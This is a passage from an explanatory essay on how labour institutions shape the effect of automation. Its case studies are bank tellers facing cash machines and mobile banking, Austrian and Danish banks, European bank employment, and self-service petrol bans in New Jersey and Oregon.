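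Works councils protect employees only within the company. German councils have considerable authority over layoffs and working conditions, but an employer may be able to avoid them by giving the work to a contractor. Suppose an hour's work costs €25 in-house, while a contractor with no collective agreement charges €17 and managing the contract costs €3. Outsourcing then saves €5 an hour. If an agreement also covers the contractor and raises its price to €24, outsourcing costs €27 and no longer saves money. Wide bargaining coverage without a works council would also remove the saving, but it would leave the employer freer to dismiss people. The combination works only if the contractor's agreement sets pay similar to the company's. A bank's call-centre contractor may be in an industry with lower agreed rates, so outsourcing can still save money in a country with high bargaining coverage.

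Danish institutions protect workers' incomes more than their existing jobs. Crouch, Streeck and colleagues (2005), in *Dialogue on 'Institutional complementarity and political economy'*, describe Denmark's relatively loose dismissal rules, very high unemployment benefit, large training effort, and penalties for people who refuse a job from the employment office. High benefits without retraining could support long spells out of work, but many people could not afford months of retraining without benefits. Together, benefits and retraining can help a redundant teller move to another employer with little loss of income, although this would look like a failure if measured by the number of tellers still at the bank.

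### From pairs to national systems

A rule that blocks one way of cutting costs may lead employers to another. The sociologist Wolfgang Streeck argued in the early 1990s that German manufacturers had faced several constraints at once. High and fairly uniform wages, secure jobs and works councils made it hard to compete on cheap standard goods, so companies turned to varied, high-quality products that needed widely trained workers. *Varieties of Capitalism* (2015) describes this strategy, known as "diversified quality production", as an alternative to mass production.

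If Streeck is right, constraints on employers can lead to better jobs, but only if together they block the cheaper options. Customers also have to be willing to pay for better products. A bank whose customers don't want more advice has little use for better-trained tellers, and it can still leave vacancies unfilled or close branches.

Hall and Soskice extend the idea to whole economies. They examine how companies deal with pay bargaining, training, finance, other companies and their own staff, and argue that the solutions in one area support those in the others. German companies could keep skilled staff through a recession partly because their banks and shareholders did not insist on high profits every year. American companies depended more on the stock market and could cut staff quickly when profits fell, so workers there had more reason to learn general skills they could take to another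 employer.

Hall and Soskice give the example of a rise in the exchange rate, which makes a country's exports more expensive abroad. British exporters tended to pass the increase on to customers to protect their profits, while German exporters tended to hold their prices to protect their market share. Hall and Soskice attribute this to finance and labour institutions. British companies needed the profits and could lay off workers if sales fell, but German companies could accept lower profits and found layoffs difficult. By the same logic, a German company might respond to a new machine by keeping surplus staff and retraining them. The theory does not imply that workers do worse overall in liberal economies, where they may find new jobs sooner.

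Hall and Gingerich (2009), in *Varieties of Capitalism and Institutional Complementarities in the Political Economy*, tested the theory statistically. They scored 20 rich countries from 0 to 1 on labour relations and on corporate governance, which is how companies are financed and controlled. A score of 0 meant companies relied on markets, and 1 meant they relied on negotiated, long-term arrangements. The United States scored 0 on both measures and Austria scored 1. The scores combined six indicators, including the coordination of wage bargaining, labour turnover and the size of the stock market.

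Hall and Gingerich then related annual growth in income per person between 1971 and 1997 to the two scores and to the scores multiplied together, with controls such as initial income and international demand. The coefficient on the multiplied scores is the bonus. It was positive in all four versions of the analysis, ranging from 2.7 to 4.0 percentage points. One version predicts these growth rates for an otherwise average country:

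| | Market-based corporate governance | Negotiated corporate governance |
|---|---|---|
| Market-based labour relations | 2.99% | 0.61% |
| Negotiated labour relations | 1.21% | 2.83% |

The bonus is 2.83 − 1.21 − 0.61 + 2.99, or 4.00 percentage points a year. Countries with the same type of arrangement in both areas appear to grow much faster than countries that mix types.

However, no country in the data had the extreme mixtures in the table. Every country that scored below 0.3 on labour relations scored below 0.5 on corporate governance, and every country that scored above 0.9 on labour relations scored above 0.7 on corporate governance. The two low growth rates, on which the size of the bonus depends, are therefore projections from countries with much milder mixtures. Each country also had one score for the whole period, so Hall and Gingerich could not compare a country before and after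 a reform. They found that the result held when they left out doubtful cases, but in one of the four versions, dropping either Denmark or Italy made the bonus statistically insignificant.

Hall and Gingerich tested for effects on economic growth, which is a poor guide to employment. In Hall and Soskice's figures for 1985 to 1998, liberal economies grew faster than coordinated ones, by 3.2 against 2.3 per cent a year, but had higher average unemployment, at 8.9 against 6.1 per cent. Switzerland's unemployment averaged only 2.5 per cent, although Hall and Gingerich's scores put it near the middle on both scales, where they expect growth to be weakest. They regard those scores as a measurement error. Their test also concerns labour relations and finance, so it does not show whether training and dismissal protection together, or any other pair of labour institutions, protect workers from automation.

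### Can researchers separate the institutions?

If countries tend to have either all of these institutions or none, comparing countries cannot show which of them matter. *Athey on Organizational Complementarities* (Klein 2007) explains the same difficulty for management practices, drawing on work by Susan Athey and Scott Stern. Suppose a researcher sees only the country with neither institution, where 70 tellers kept their jobs, and the country with both, where 90 did. The 20 extra jobs could be 2 from training, 4 from protection and a bonus of 14 from combining them, or 10 from each institution and no bonus.

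Hall and Soskice predict this clustering, because they expect countries with one type of arrangement to develop complementary ones elsewhere. The more accurate their theory is, the fewer mixed countries there will be to test it on. Clustering may also have a political origin. *Institutional complementarities in the dynamic comparative analysis of capitalism* argues that researchers should treat institutions as political compromises reached in particular historical conditions. A strong labour movement, for example, might win dismissal protection and training rights, and also directly persuade employers to keep their staff. Researchers could then attribute to the institutions an effect that came from the strength of the unions.

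In the exchange published by Crouch and colleagues, Peter Hall points out that if labour institutions work differently under different systems of corporate governance, studies that leave out governance will usually give misleading results.

Researchers can partly get around this problem by looking at history, because institutions that now appear together often arose separately. Streeck's account of Japan in the same exchange starts in the early twentieth century, when employers short of labour stopped hiring from one another. Unions won job guarantees after the Second World War, and the banking system that later helped companies keep those promises came from government development policy. Researchers can use the time between such developments, or later reforms, to study one institution changing while the others stay the same, but they still have to allow for everything else that changed in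 those years.

### What country types leave out

A country label also hides differences between employers. Milgrom and Roberts describe the largest Japanese companies, but smaller ones, which produced most of the country's output, often had quite different practices. Labels can also go out of date. By 2005, Hall had noted that many German companies seemed to be abandoning some forms of cooperation that employers' associations had organised.

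Workers' views do not follow the types closely either. Gingrich and Wu used a 2020 OECD survey to compare how people in the United States, Canada and a number of European countries felt about technology at work. Among manufacturing workers, those in the United States, Italy and Greece were the most worried, although the three countries have very different institutions. Differences between countries were mostly insignificant once they controlled for other factors. Gingrich and Wu regard their measures as crude, and workers' fears may be a poor guide to what will happen to their jobs.

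Defenders of the types accept much of this. Hall and Soskice claim only that there are broad national differences, with room for variation between regions, industries and companies. Hall and Thelen respond to the charge that the approach neglects change by arguing that institutions last partly because they benefit the groups that support them. This allows for change when those benefits or groups shift, so current bargaining coverage and the number of workplaces with a council would be more useful to a forecaster than a fixed label.

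Different institutions can also serve the same purpose, so a checklist of institutions is an unreliable way to compare countries. Germany used industry-wide pay to discourage companies from hiring away each other's trained staff. Large Japanese companies had much the same effect by recruiting almost only school-leavers and graduates, which left experienced workers few comparable jobs to move to. Employers could then safely pay for training that was useful elsewhere, including graduate degrees in business and law. A researcher who recorded only industry-wide bargaining would miss the Japanese arrangement.

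Denmark is harder still for the theory to explain, because Hall and Gingerich's test favours countries with similar arrangements throughout, while Denmark combines easy dismissal with generous public support. In the 2005 exchange, Colin Crouch argues that institutions are complementary in the strictest sense when they make up for each other's weaknesses, though he thinks such cases may be relatively rare. His example is German qualifications, which workers can take to a new employer in a labour market where people otherwise move little. Hall agrees that different institutions can serve the same purpose. Researchers could therefore classify countries by function, such as how much it costs an employer to replace a worker or how much income a dismissed worker loses. They would have to measure these before the technology arrived, because if they called a country protective on the grounds that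 its workers fared well, they could not then use it as evidence that protection helped those workers.

### Who bears the loss

Institutions that protect current employees may shift the losses to other people. In Japan, large companies could protect permanent staff partly by taking work away from outside suppliers when demand was weak. Milgrom and Roberts note that it was "actually important" that smaller companies did not offer the same job guarantees. Because companies with protected staff may also hire less, the teller example looks different if it includes people hired during the same five years:

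| | Original tellers kept | New hires | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither institution | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| Training only | 72 | 15 | 87 |
| Protection only | 74 | 8 | 82 |
| Both | 90 | 2 | 92 |

The bonus falls from 14 jobs to 8, and dismissal protection alone now reduces total employment from 85 to 82.

Automation can also lower pay. Haslberger (2021), in *Technological Change and Labour Market Institutions*, found that robots reduced the relative wages of routine manufacturing jobs, particularly in countries with strong protection for temporary workers.

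Hall replies that current employees may gain most from such institutions while others still gain something. Whether others gain depends on what the institutions are compared with. German wage coordination may seem to leave outsiders worse off than they would be in a Germany without unions, but better off than in one where powerful unions bargain without coordinating. In the teller example, newcomers get 2 jobs with both institutions and 15 with neither, so to be better off with both they would need to gain in other ways, such as from faster growth or better training.

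## Bank tellers, cash machines and mobile banking

The bank tellers in the previous tables were hypothetical, but real ones are a good test of the institutional argument because the technology did much the same work everywhere. Cash machines spread through the rich countries from the 1970s, and smartphone banking from about 2010. The main weakness of the evidence is that American data cover tellers, while European data cover all bank employees, including managers and programmers, so comparisons between the two can only be rough.

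### Why American teller jobs survived the cash machine

Chemical Bank installed the first American cash machine on Long Island in 1969, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. When Citibank invested $50 million in the machines in 1977, most customers at one branch in Queens still preferred to wait for a teller. Banks persisted because the savings were large. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, puts the cost of a transaction at 27 cents by machine and $1.07 by teller. The United States had 31 machines per million people in 1975 and 1,135 by 2000.

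Autor (2015) reports in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* that the number of tellers still rose, from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Tellers' share of the growing workforce fell, but the collapse in their numbers that many people expected did not happen.

Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, attributes this to growth in the number of branches. Between 1988 and 2004, the average number of tellers in an urban branch fell from 20 to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. This is the same demand response described earlier for cotton cloth.

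The growth in branches did not fully offset the fall in tellers per branch. A market with 100 branches in 1988 had 2,000 tellers. By 2004 it had 143 branches and 1,859 tellers, or 7 per cent fewer. It would have needed 154 branches to keep every job. The national increase must therefore have come from smaller towns or from other years.

### Branching rules

Deregulation contributed to the boom, as did cheaper branches. American states had long limited where a bank could open branches, and many relaxed these limits in the 1980s and 1990s for both in-state and out-of-state banks. Banks that entered a rival's territory usually did so by opening or buying branches there. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, attribute the long expansion to this deregulation and the mergers that followed. Autor mentions deregulation as a second influence alongside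 the cash machine.

Neither Bessen nor Autor divides the growth in branches between cash machines and deregulation, but the estimated effect of the machines depends heavily on that division. The table starts from the same 100 branches and 2,000 tellers, and excludes the branches that deregulation would have produced without the machines.

| Share of branch growth due to cash machines | Branches in 2004 without deregulation | Tellers | Change since 1988 |
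|---|---|---|---|
| All | 143 | 1,859 | −7% |
| Half | about 122 | 1,580 | −21% |
| None | 100 | 1,300 | −35% |

The cash machine eliminated very few urban teller jobs if it caused nearly all of the growth in branches, but more than a third of them if deregulation did. In the second case, the jobs at new branches hid the loss. Even this range is uncertain, because deregulation may have spread the same customers over more branches. Each branch would then have needed fewer tellers with or without machines, so some of the fall from 20 to 13 tellers per branch may not be due to automation.

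Forecasters therefore also need to know a country's product-market rules, which govern what firms may sell and where. A bank that may not open branches in the next county has little chance to add jobs when branches become cheaper to run. Other laws affected the technology itself. The think tank Brookings says that federal consumer protection for debit cards helped cash machines to spread, and that the Check 21 Act of 2003 helped make it possible to deposit cheques by phone. Branching reform created teller jobs and the cheque law probably helped to remove them later, but neither concerned dismissal or collective bargaining.

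### From tellers to sellers

For the tellers who remained, handling cash mattered less, and banks wanted staff who could get to know customers and sell them loans, credit cards and investments. Autor warns that this change helped only some tellers, since one who can count money but can't sell is unlikely to do well at a modern bank.

*From Tellers to Sellers* (Regini, Kitay and Baethge, 1999) brings together studies of banks in Australia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, usually covering four banks in each country. In country after country, managers had come to treat conversations with customers as opportunities to sell. They often set individual sales targets, and some tied bonuses to them. The old career path inside a bank broke down, and staff who served the mass market tended to get a narrower range of tasks. Processing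 work moved to large central offices, where jobs became more repetitive.

Managers made this change under very different labour laws, so labour institutions do not explain well why it happened, though they help to explain how. In German banks, employers negotiated the change with workers' representatives, while American managers mostly decided alone.

American banks also differed greatly from one another. Keltner and Finegold, who studied the United States for the book, found that two of their four banks offered a standardised service with low-skilled staff, while the other two invested in training and tried to compete on quality. All four faced the same federal labour law. A researcher who compared one of the low-skill banks with a German bank might have credited the gap to Germany's institutions, although the other two American banks had closed much of it by choice. Four banks are far too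 few to show how common each strategy was, but they do show that a single bank does not reliably represent its country.

### Austria and Denmark

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between Austria and Denmark, two small countries with similar banks but different dismissal rules. *Employment Restructuring and Flexibility in Austrian and Danish Banking* (Mayer, Andersen and Muller, 2001) covers the industry in both countries from 1987 to 1999. In the late 1980s, both had several hundred banks, most of them small, with dense branch networks, strong unions, strong employers' associations and industry-wide pay agreements.

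Danish banks could make employees redundant without a particular reason and at little cost. In Austria, savings bank employees could move after ten years to a contract that made dismissal practically impossible. Other large Austrian banks had to pay a monthly pension to employees they made redundant after 15 years of service if those employees were too young for a state pension.

| | Austria | Denmark |
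|---|---|---|
| Bank employees in 1987 | 67,612 | 53,411 |
| Bank employees in 1999 | 74,775 | 41,787 |
| Change | +11% | −22% |
| Staff costs in 1987, as a share of the balance sheet | 0.90% | 1.46% |
| Two largest banks' share of the market in 1998 | 28.5% | 60% |

Denmark's largest bank, Den Danske Bank, cut about 4,500 jobs, or a quarter of its staff, and its nearest rival, Unibank, cut about a fifth. They used compulsory redundancies, almost stopped recruiting trainees, and offered early retirement to older and less skilled staff. Managers and the union also set up "job banks" to help dismissed staff find work, which fits the Danish practice of protecting workers' incomes more than their current jobs.

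The largest Austrian banks did not dismiss anyone against their will. Creditanstalt cut 1,000 jobs in three years, mainly by offering early retirement to women over 50 and men over 55 and topping up their pensions to the normal level. Before the euro was introduced, the white-collar union negotiated a promise that no one would lose their job because of it, and banks planned to retrain foreign-currency cashiers as advisers.

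The difference in numbers is much harder to attribute to dismissal law. Danish banks had been through a financial crisis and made a loss in 1992, while Austrian banks stayed profitable. Danish staff costs were also already far higher, and the crisis had pushed Danish banks into mergers that closed many branches, while the number of Austrian branches hardly changed. Staff cuts were more similar at the banks that restructured on a large scale. Bank Austria and Creditanstalt together cut 15 per cent of their staff after 1991, compared with 20 to 25 per cent at the two big Danish banks. That gap of 5 to 10 points is a better estimate of the rules' effect than the 33-point gap between the national totals, though the crisis probably accounts for part of it too.

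Austrian banks also got round the rules by moving data processing, payments and some sales work to companies outside the banking agreements. Mobile advisers and staff in "bank shops" inside supermarkets usually came under the retail agreement, with lower basic pay, less job security and Saturday work. These people are probably missing from the count of bank employees, so the total does not show how their jobs compared with the old ones. Part-time work grew from 9.2 to 12.5 per cent of Austrian bank staff between 1990 and 1998, so hours worked rose by less than the number of people.

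Mayer and colleagues compared what employers with similar unions and pay agreements did when dismissal was easy and when it was hard. They studied mergers and competition as well as technology, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of cash machines.

### Mobile banking

In the United States, the number of teller jobs began to fall just as economists were making the occupation a well-known example of one that had survived automation. The table takes its 1980 figure from Autor and the rest from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The 2002 count comes from the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, and the May 2007 and May 2020 counts come from later rounds of the same survey. The 2010 and 2025 figures come from the 2012 and 2026 editions of the Bureau's *Tellers*, a careers guide with forecasts. Because the sources differ, small differences between neighbouring years mean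 little.

| Year | American tellers |
|---|---|
| 1980 | about 500,000 |
| 2002 | 526,750 |
| 2007 | 607,960 |
| 2010 | 560,000 |
| 2020 | 423,570 |
| 2025 | 339,200 |

Oks attributes the loss of teller jobs to the smartphone. Cash machines took over some of the tellers' tasks, but customers still came to the branch, and banks could use the tellers' spare time for selling. Banking apps removed the reason to visit, so banks no longer needed the counter. Oks concludes that workers are much more likely to lose their jobs when a technology replaces the whole way of doing business than when it does some of their tasks. Bank of America closed about 40 per cent of its branches between 2008 and 2025, and its workforce fell from 288,000 in 2010 to 204,000 in 2018. Mobile banking also created jobs for software developers and customer service staff, but few tellers could move into the better-paid ones.

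*The Decline of Bank Branching* (2025), by Narayanan and colleagues, shows that the United States had more than 90,000 bank branches at the peak and has lost about 20,000 since, with closures outnumbering openings every year from 2010. Banks closed branches fastest where customers readily moved their money in search of better interest rates. In recent years they closed about 5 per cent of branches a year in the areas where customers did this most and under 2 per cent where they did it least. Customers who move their money readily are also the most likely to bank by phone, so their branches have fewer visitors. The bank also earns less from their deposits, because it can't pay these customers low interest without losing them. The paper reports that lending played little part in decisions to close branches.

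Closures explain only part of the fall in tellers, however. Between 2010 and 2025 the number of branches fell by roughly 22 per cent and the number of tellers by 39 per cent, so the remaining branches have about a fifth fewer tellers each on average. Some of that is also due to phones, since a quieter branch needs fewer staff, but better cash machines may have contributed. The government counts also suggest that teller numbers were already falling between 2007 and 2010, during the financial crisis, when few customers had a banking app. Oks is probably right about the main cause, but draws too sharp a contrast between phones and cash machines. Oks also counts only full-time tellers, whose number halved between 2010 and 2022, which makes the fall look steeper than it was for all tellers.

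The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not foresee the decline in teller jobs, although it expected online and mobile banking to reduce demand for tellers. In 2012 it forecast 567,300 tellers by 2020, about 1 per cent more than in 2010. It expected growth in branches to slow, but branches had begun to close. Its own survey found 423,570 tellers in May 2020, a quarter below the forecast, and the pandemic can account for only part of the difference.

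It is less clear how many American tellers were dismissed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 44,700 fewer tellers by 2035, or about 4,500 a year, but 26,800 openings a year as people retire or move to other work. A bank with that much turnover can cut its counter staff without dismissing anyone by leaving vacancies unfilled, however strict the law on dismissal. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* finds that advertisements for tellers have fallen by almost two-thirds since 2010, reducing the supply of one of the better entry-level jobs for people without a degree. Only 4 per cent of tellers move up to better-paid roles such as loan officer.

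### Bank staff in Europe since 2010

Mobile banking reached European countries at about the same time, but their branches closed at different rates. *Banking Without Branches* (Amberg and Becker, 2024) reports that the number of bank branches in OECD countries fell by almost 30 per cent between 2008 and 2022. The number did not change in Austria or Japan between 2007 and 2022. Smartphones were common in both countries, so the technology alone did not cause the closures elsewhere.

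Il Sole 24 Ore's *Banking sector* reports figures on bank employees that the Italian bank union Fabi calculated from European Central Bank data. Three countries appear in both sources.

| Country | Branches, 2007–2022 | Bank employees, 2010–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | −65% | −36% |
| Italy | −42% | −20% |
| France | −22% | −8% |

Job losses closely tracked branch closures, and in each country the percentage fall in staff was about a third to a half of the percentage fall in branches. All three countries have wide collective bargaining coverage and fairly strict dismissal rules by international standards, yet Spanish banks cut more than four times as large a share of their staff as French banks did.

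Spain's recent history explains much of the gap. In the late 1980s it lifted the rules that kept savings banks to their home regions, and the banks expanded much as American ones did. Bank employment kept growing, by 7 per cent in the years up to 2010. Then the property market collapsed, the state rescued many of the savings banks, and mergers left a far more concentrated industry with 95,000 fewer employees. As in the United States, looser branching rules had supported jobs that later turned out to be vulnerable.

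German bank employment fell by a fifth between 2000 and 2010, from about 776,000 to 616,000, as savings banks, regional banks and cooperatives merged. It fell by another 15 per cent after 2010. The number of American tellers grew slightly between roughly 2000 and 2010. The two series count different things, and tellers may have been safer than other bank staff, but the comparison does not support the idea that stronger labour institutions, such as Germany's works councils and industry-wide agreements, kept more people in bank jobs.

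Italy provides the best evidence that national arrangements affect the number of bank jobs. Since 2000, its banks have paid into a Solidarity Fund that lets older employees leave early and voluntarily, and since 2012 a separate Employment Fund has supported the hiring of young people. Banks and unions also follow an unwritten rule of one new recruit for every two departures. Lando Maria Sileoni, who leads the banking union Fabi, says the Solidarity Fund sets Italy apart from the rest of Europe. He says bank employment has fallen by 30 per cent in the EU and 20 per cent in Italy.

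That comparison is probably wrong. Fabi's starting figure for the EU, 3.05 million employees, matches the European Central Bank's (2012) figure for the end of 2011, when the United Kingdom was still a member. The 2025 figure excludes the United Kingdom. Spain, Italy, Germany and France together lost 18 per cent of their bank staff, so the rest of the EU would have had to lose 44 per cent to produce the EU total. Compared with the other three large countries, Italy did about as well as average and worse than Germany and France.

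The funds may still have saved jobs, because no one knows what Italian banks would have done without them. The Employment Fund had supported 41,841 new hires by early 2025. If banks would have made none of those hires otherwise, the workforce would have shrunk by 33 per cent instead of 20. That is the most the hiring scheme could have achieved, and its real effect is probably much smaller, since banks replace some leavers anyway. The number of departures was also flexible. Sileoni says that when banks revise their plans, they often raise the number first agreed with the unions by 15 to 20 per cent, which suggests that the agreements control how people leave more than how many leave.

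Italy and the United States differ more clearly in who bears the losses. In Italy, banks pay for early departures and older staff leave by choice, while people looking for a first job get roughly one place for every two that open up. In the United States, the occupation shrinks largely as people leave it, so applicants seem to bear most of the loss and banks seem to avoid most of the cost.

Branch closures also hurt people outside banking, whom a collective agreement for bank staff does not protect. Sweden went from almost 1,900 branches in 2001 to around 750 in 2023, and Amberg and Becker studied the effect on local firms. Because banks may close branches where business is already poor, the researchers predicted how many branches each municipality would lose for reasons unrelated to its own economy. They based this on each bank's closures across the whole country, weighted by its share of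 the municipality's branches. Closing 30 per cent of a municipality's branches reduced lending to local firms by 12 per cent over four years and their sales by 4.6 per cent. Fewer new firms started up. Employment at existing firms did not fall measurably overall, but it did at those that relied on credit lines.

Sweden's four main banks also closed different shares of their branches. Between 2001 and 2023, SEB closed 54 per cent and Swedbank 76 per cent, although both operated under the same labour law and almost all their customers had taken up internet banking.

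### AI in banks

Total bank employment so far shows no sign of a break in trend due to AI. The number of bank employees in the EU fell by 0.8 per cent in 2025, according to the European Central Bank's *EU structural financial indicators* (2026), and it fell in only 16 of the 27 member states. In the four large countries above, the average fall since 2010 was about 1.3 per cent a year. These totals could easily hide cuts in particular jobs, and one year is too short to rule out a later acceleration. Banks and unions blame job losses on AI, mergers and digital banking, but these figures do not separate the effects of the three.

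The American forecast of 13 per cent fewer tellers by 2035 also excludes generative AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics bases it on mobile deposits, video kiosks that let one teller serve several branches, and cash machines that can issue debit cards or spot forged notes. The 2012 forecast was wrong because it underestimated a technology it had already identified, and this one may be wrong for the same reason.

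The OECD surveyed workers and employers in finance and manufacturing in seven countries in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Most workers who used AI thought it had improved their performance, and those whose employers had trained or consulted them tended to report better results. Employers who consult their staff may also be better employers in other ways. The survey is a useful baseline for job quality, but it excluded people who had already lost their jobs.

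Oks expects AI to eliminate relatively few jobs while firms fit it into existing roles, and many more once they organise their work around it. If so, the rights of unions and works councils would help workers most in the early phase, when there is a specific plan to challenge. In 2025, for example, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. The Finance Sector Union challenged the decision, arguing that calls were increasing, and the bank reversed it.

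Hall and Soskice classify Australia as a liberal market economy, so the country's type would not have predicted the outcome. But the bank conceded that it had been wrong to treat the roles as redundant. The union may therefore have corrected a mistake about what the bot could do, rather than saved jobs that the bot had made unnecessary.

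## Cashiers, self-service and electronic payment

Customers do part of the teller's job when they use a cash machine, and petrol stations and supermarkets have shifted work to customers in the same way. Petrol stations allow a clearer comparison than banks, because some governments banned self-service while neighbouring governments allowed the same pumps.

### Two technologies at the till

Electronic payment, which includes cards, QR codes that customers scan with a phone, and instant bank transfers, changes how money moves from the customer to the shop. Self-service shifts work to customers, who scan their own shopping or fill their own tank. Modern self-checkouts often combine the two, but each removes different tasks.

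| Task | Staffed till with electronic payment | Self-checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning the goods | Cashier | Customer |
| Bagging | Cashier or customer, depending on the country | Customer |
| Counting cash and giving change | Disappears | Machine, if it accepts cash |
| Checking ages, fixing errors, watching for theft | Cashier | Supervisor |

*Pseudo-Automation* (2024), a study of American cashiers, takes its title from technology that shifts work from employees to customers. A self-checkout machine can't pick up a bag of carrots and find the barcode, so the customer has to.

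Electronic payment alone saves a shop only a little labour. If a cashier spends two minutes on each customer, and paying by card takes 15 seconds less than paying in cash, a supermarket with 40 cashiers could manage with 35. Combining electronic payment with self-service can save much more labour. At a petrol station, customers who fill their own tanks and pay at the pump need no attendant.

Instant payment systems include Swish in Sweden, Pix in Brazil and UPI in India, while people in China commonly pay with the apps Alipay and WeChat Pay. In a supermarket these do roughly what a card does. They make more difference to small sellers, because a printed QR code is much cheaper than a card terminal. A street vendor who starts to accept Pix has no cashier to dismiss, so dismissal law and works councils are irrelevant to her, and the effect on her depends on whether she sells more. The number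 of instant payments is therefore a poor measure of how cashiers are affected, because it can rise quickly either when supermarkets close tills or when people who always worked alone stop handling cash.

### Self-service at American petrol stations

A petrol station in Los Angeles offered self-service as early as 1947, but by 1969 only about 1 per cent of American stations did. The share rose from 8 per cent in 1972 to 80 per cent in 1997. Oil prices jumped twice in the 1970s, which made drivers more eager to save a few cents a gallon. Cars also needed fewer checks of oil, belts and hoses at each visit, so attendants had less to do besides pumping petrol.

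Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017), in *Customer-Employee Substitution*, estimated how much labour the change saved. They used government census records from 1977, 1982, 1987 and 1992, covering about a third of American stations each time. The records give each station's total staff but not how many of them were attendants, so Basker and colleagues worked out the number from the petrol sold:

L = α × G ÷ 278,460

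Here L is the number of attendants and G is the number of gallons sold in a year. The figure 278,460 is the number of gallons one person could pump in a year of 34-hour weeks if each fill-up took four minutes and delivered 10.5 gallons, with no gaps between cars. The number α is the attendants needed for each car at the pump, and it can differ between full service and self-service.

Basker and colleagues estimated α for each type of pump by relating each station's total staff to the gallons it sold through each type. They compared stations with themselves over time and controlled for conditions in each state and year, and for whether the station had a shop or repaired cars. Many stations had rounded their sales figures, which would have distorted the result, so the researchers used the number of pumps to correct for this.

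The preferred estimates of α are 1.58 for full service and about 1.22 for self-service. A station selling 700,000 gallons a year would therefore need four attendants for full service and three for self-service, or about a quarter fewer. Other estimates put the reduction between about a sixth and about a half. Stations chose when to convert, and those already planning to cut staff may have been more likely to convert, which would make the reduction look too large.

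Self-service removed the attendant's main task, but most of these stations still needed someone to take the money, which may be why the estimate is only a quarter. Even in 1993, after the study period, Mobil, the leading installer of card readers at pumps, had them in fewer than a quarter of its stations. The estimate therefore mostly reflects self-service without electronic payment at the pump, and stations with both could probably save more.

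Converting an average pump at a mixed station to self-service would have saved about $1,680 a year in wages, but the station would have lost between $5,740 and $10,740 by giving up the higher price for full service. Basker and colleagues take this as a sign that stations charged drivers who wanted an attendant much more than the attendant cost.

Stations in states with higher minimum wages converted more of their pumps, much as manufacturers in such states bought more robots.

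### What the bans protected

New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949 and Oregon in 1951, and a few towns in Massachusetts and New York also banned it. Japan banned it until 1998, and South Africa still did when Oregon's ban ended, according to Fortune (2023). In the American places with bans, fewer than 5 per cent of pumps were self-service over the years Basker and colleagues studied, compared with 70 per cent elsewhere.

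New Jersey's ban on self-service gas began as a dispute between businesses. *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (Knee Regulatory Research Center, 2026) describes a small station that offered self-service at lower prices in the 1940s. Larger rivals asked the state to ban it, citing safety and jobs. Safety may have been a fair concern with the pumps of the time, but the rivals also wanted to avoid competition.

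The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2022* shows the effect on jobs. Its count of attendants includes people who service cars and boats at garages and dealers, so other states have attendants too. The last row below is calculated from the national total.

| | Attendants, May 2022 | Per 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 9,820 | 2.4 |
| Oregon | 7,030 | 3.7 |
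| Rest of the United States | 82,750 | 0.6 |

New Jersey would have had about 7,400 fewer attendants, and Oregon about 5,900 fewer, if they had employed them at the same rate as the rest of the country. The New Jersey figure is close to the Knee center's estimate of 7,000 petrol attendants in the state. The extra jobs made up about 0.2 per cent of all employment in New Jersey and 0.3 per cent in Oregon. New Jersey's attendants earned an average of $14.68 an hour, below the average of $15.55 for the occupation.

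The total number of jobs saved is probably smaller, because stations that switch to self-service often add other work. Basker and colleagues found that self-service was more common at stations with a convenience store, which needs cashiers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Gasoline Stations*, American petrol stations employed 31,130 attendants and 546,440 cashiers in 2007. The Bureau's later figures show 18,880 attendants and 589,470 cashiers in 2025. Some attendants could have become cashiers, but these counts don't show how many did.

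Fuel attendants made up a share of jobs several times larger in New Jersey and Oregon than in the states around them because the two states' laws restricted self-service pumps. Differences in union strength or dismissal rules would not have predicted this gap, and federal labour law was the same in all these states. Bank branching rules had a similar influence on the employment of tellers.

### After Oregon's ban

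Oregon ended its ban in stages. From 2018, stations in counties with fewer than 40,000 people could offer self-service at any time of day. The economist Vitor Melo compared petrol prices in those counties with prices elsewhere, before and after the change. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Melo estimates that prices fell by 4.4 cents a gallon, saving a household with three drivers about $90 a year.

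For a station selling 700,000 gallons a year, a price drop of 4.4 cents a gallon comes to $30,800. That is close to the $32,080 that the average Oregon attendant earned in 2022, and Basker and colleagues estimate that a station of this size saves the pay of one attendant. The two studies cover different decades, and the close match may be partly luck, but together they suggest that drivers in a state with a ban pay most of the extra attendants' wages.

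In May 2022, more than four years after the change, attendants still held 6.0 of every thousand jobs in the rural east of Oregon and 6.6 in the rural centre, compared with 1.1 in rural Kansas. Not every county in those areas was small enough to qualify in 2018. Habit may also have slowed the shift to self-service. Drivers who have never filled a tank have to learn how, and Basker and colleagues suggest that those who have learned are more willing to do it again.

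The rest of the state followed in August 2023. According to the State of Oregon's *Self-Serve Fueling*, stations in 20 rural counties can be entirely self-service. In the other 16, stations must staff at least half their pumps, offer self-service only while an attendant is available, and charge the same price at both kinds of pump. The price rule matters because American stations had used discounts to persuade drivers to pump their own gas.

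Legislators included the half-and-half rule to protect jobs. Reason's *Oregon Partially Repeals Ban on Adults Fueling Their Own Cars* reports that when an industry representative asked for full self-service, committee chair Dacia Grayber replied, "We're not in the business of jobs destruction." She said the bill would not have had a hearing without the rule. The union UFCW Local 555, which represents some supermarket workers, still campaigned to reverse the change.

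Oregon had about 6,270 attendants in 2025, 11 per cent fewer than in May 2022, according to America by Numbers, a website that republishes government figures. The number of petrol station attendants nationwide rose by 11 per cent over the same period, so a national decline does not explain Oregon's fall. The comparison is rough because these are survey estimates and the Oregon figure includes people who work in garages.

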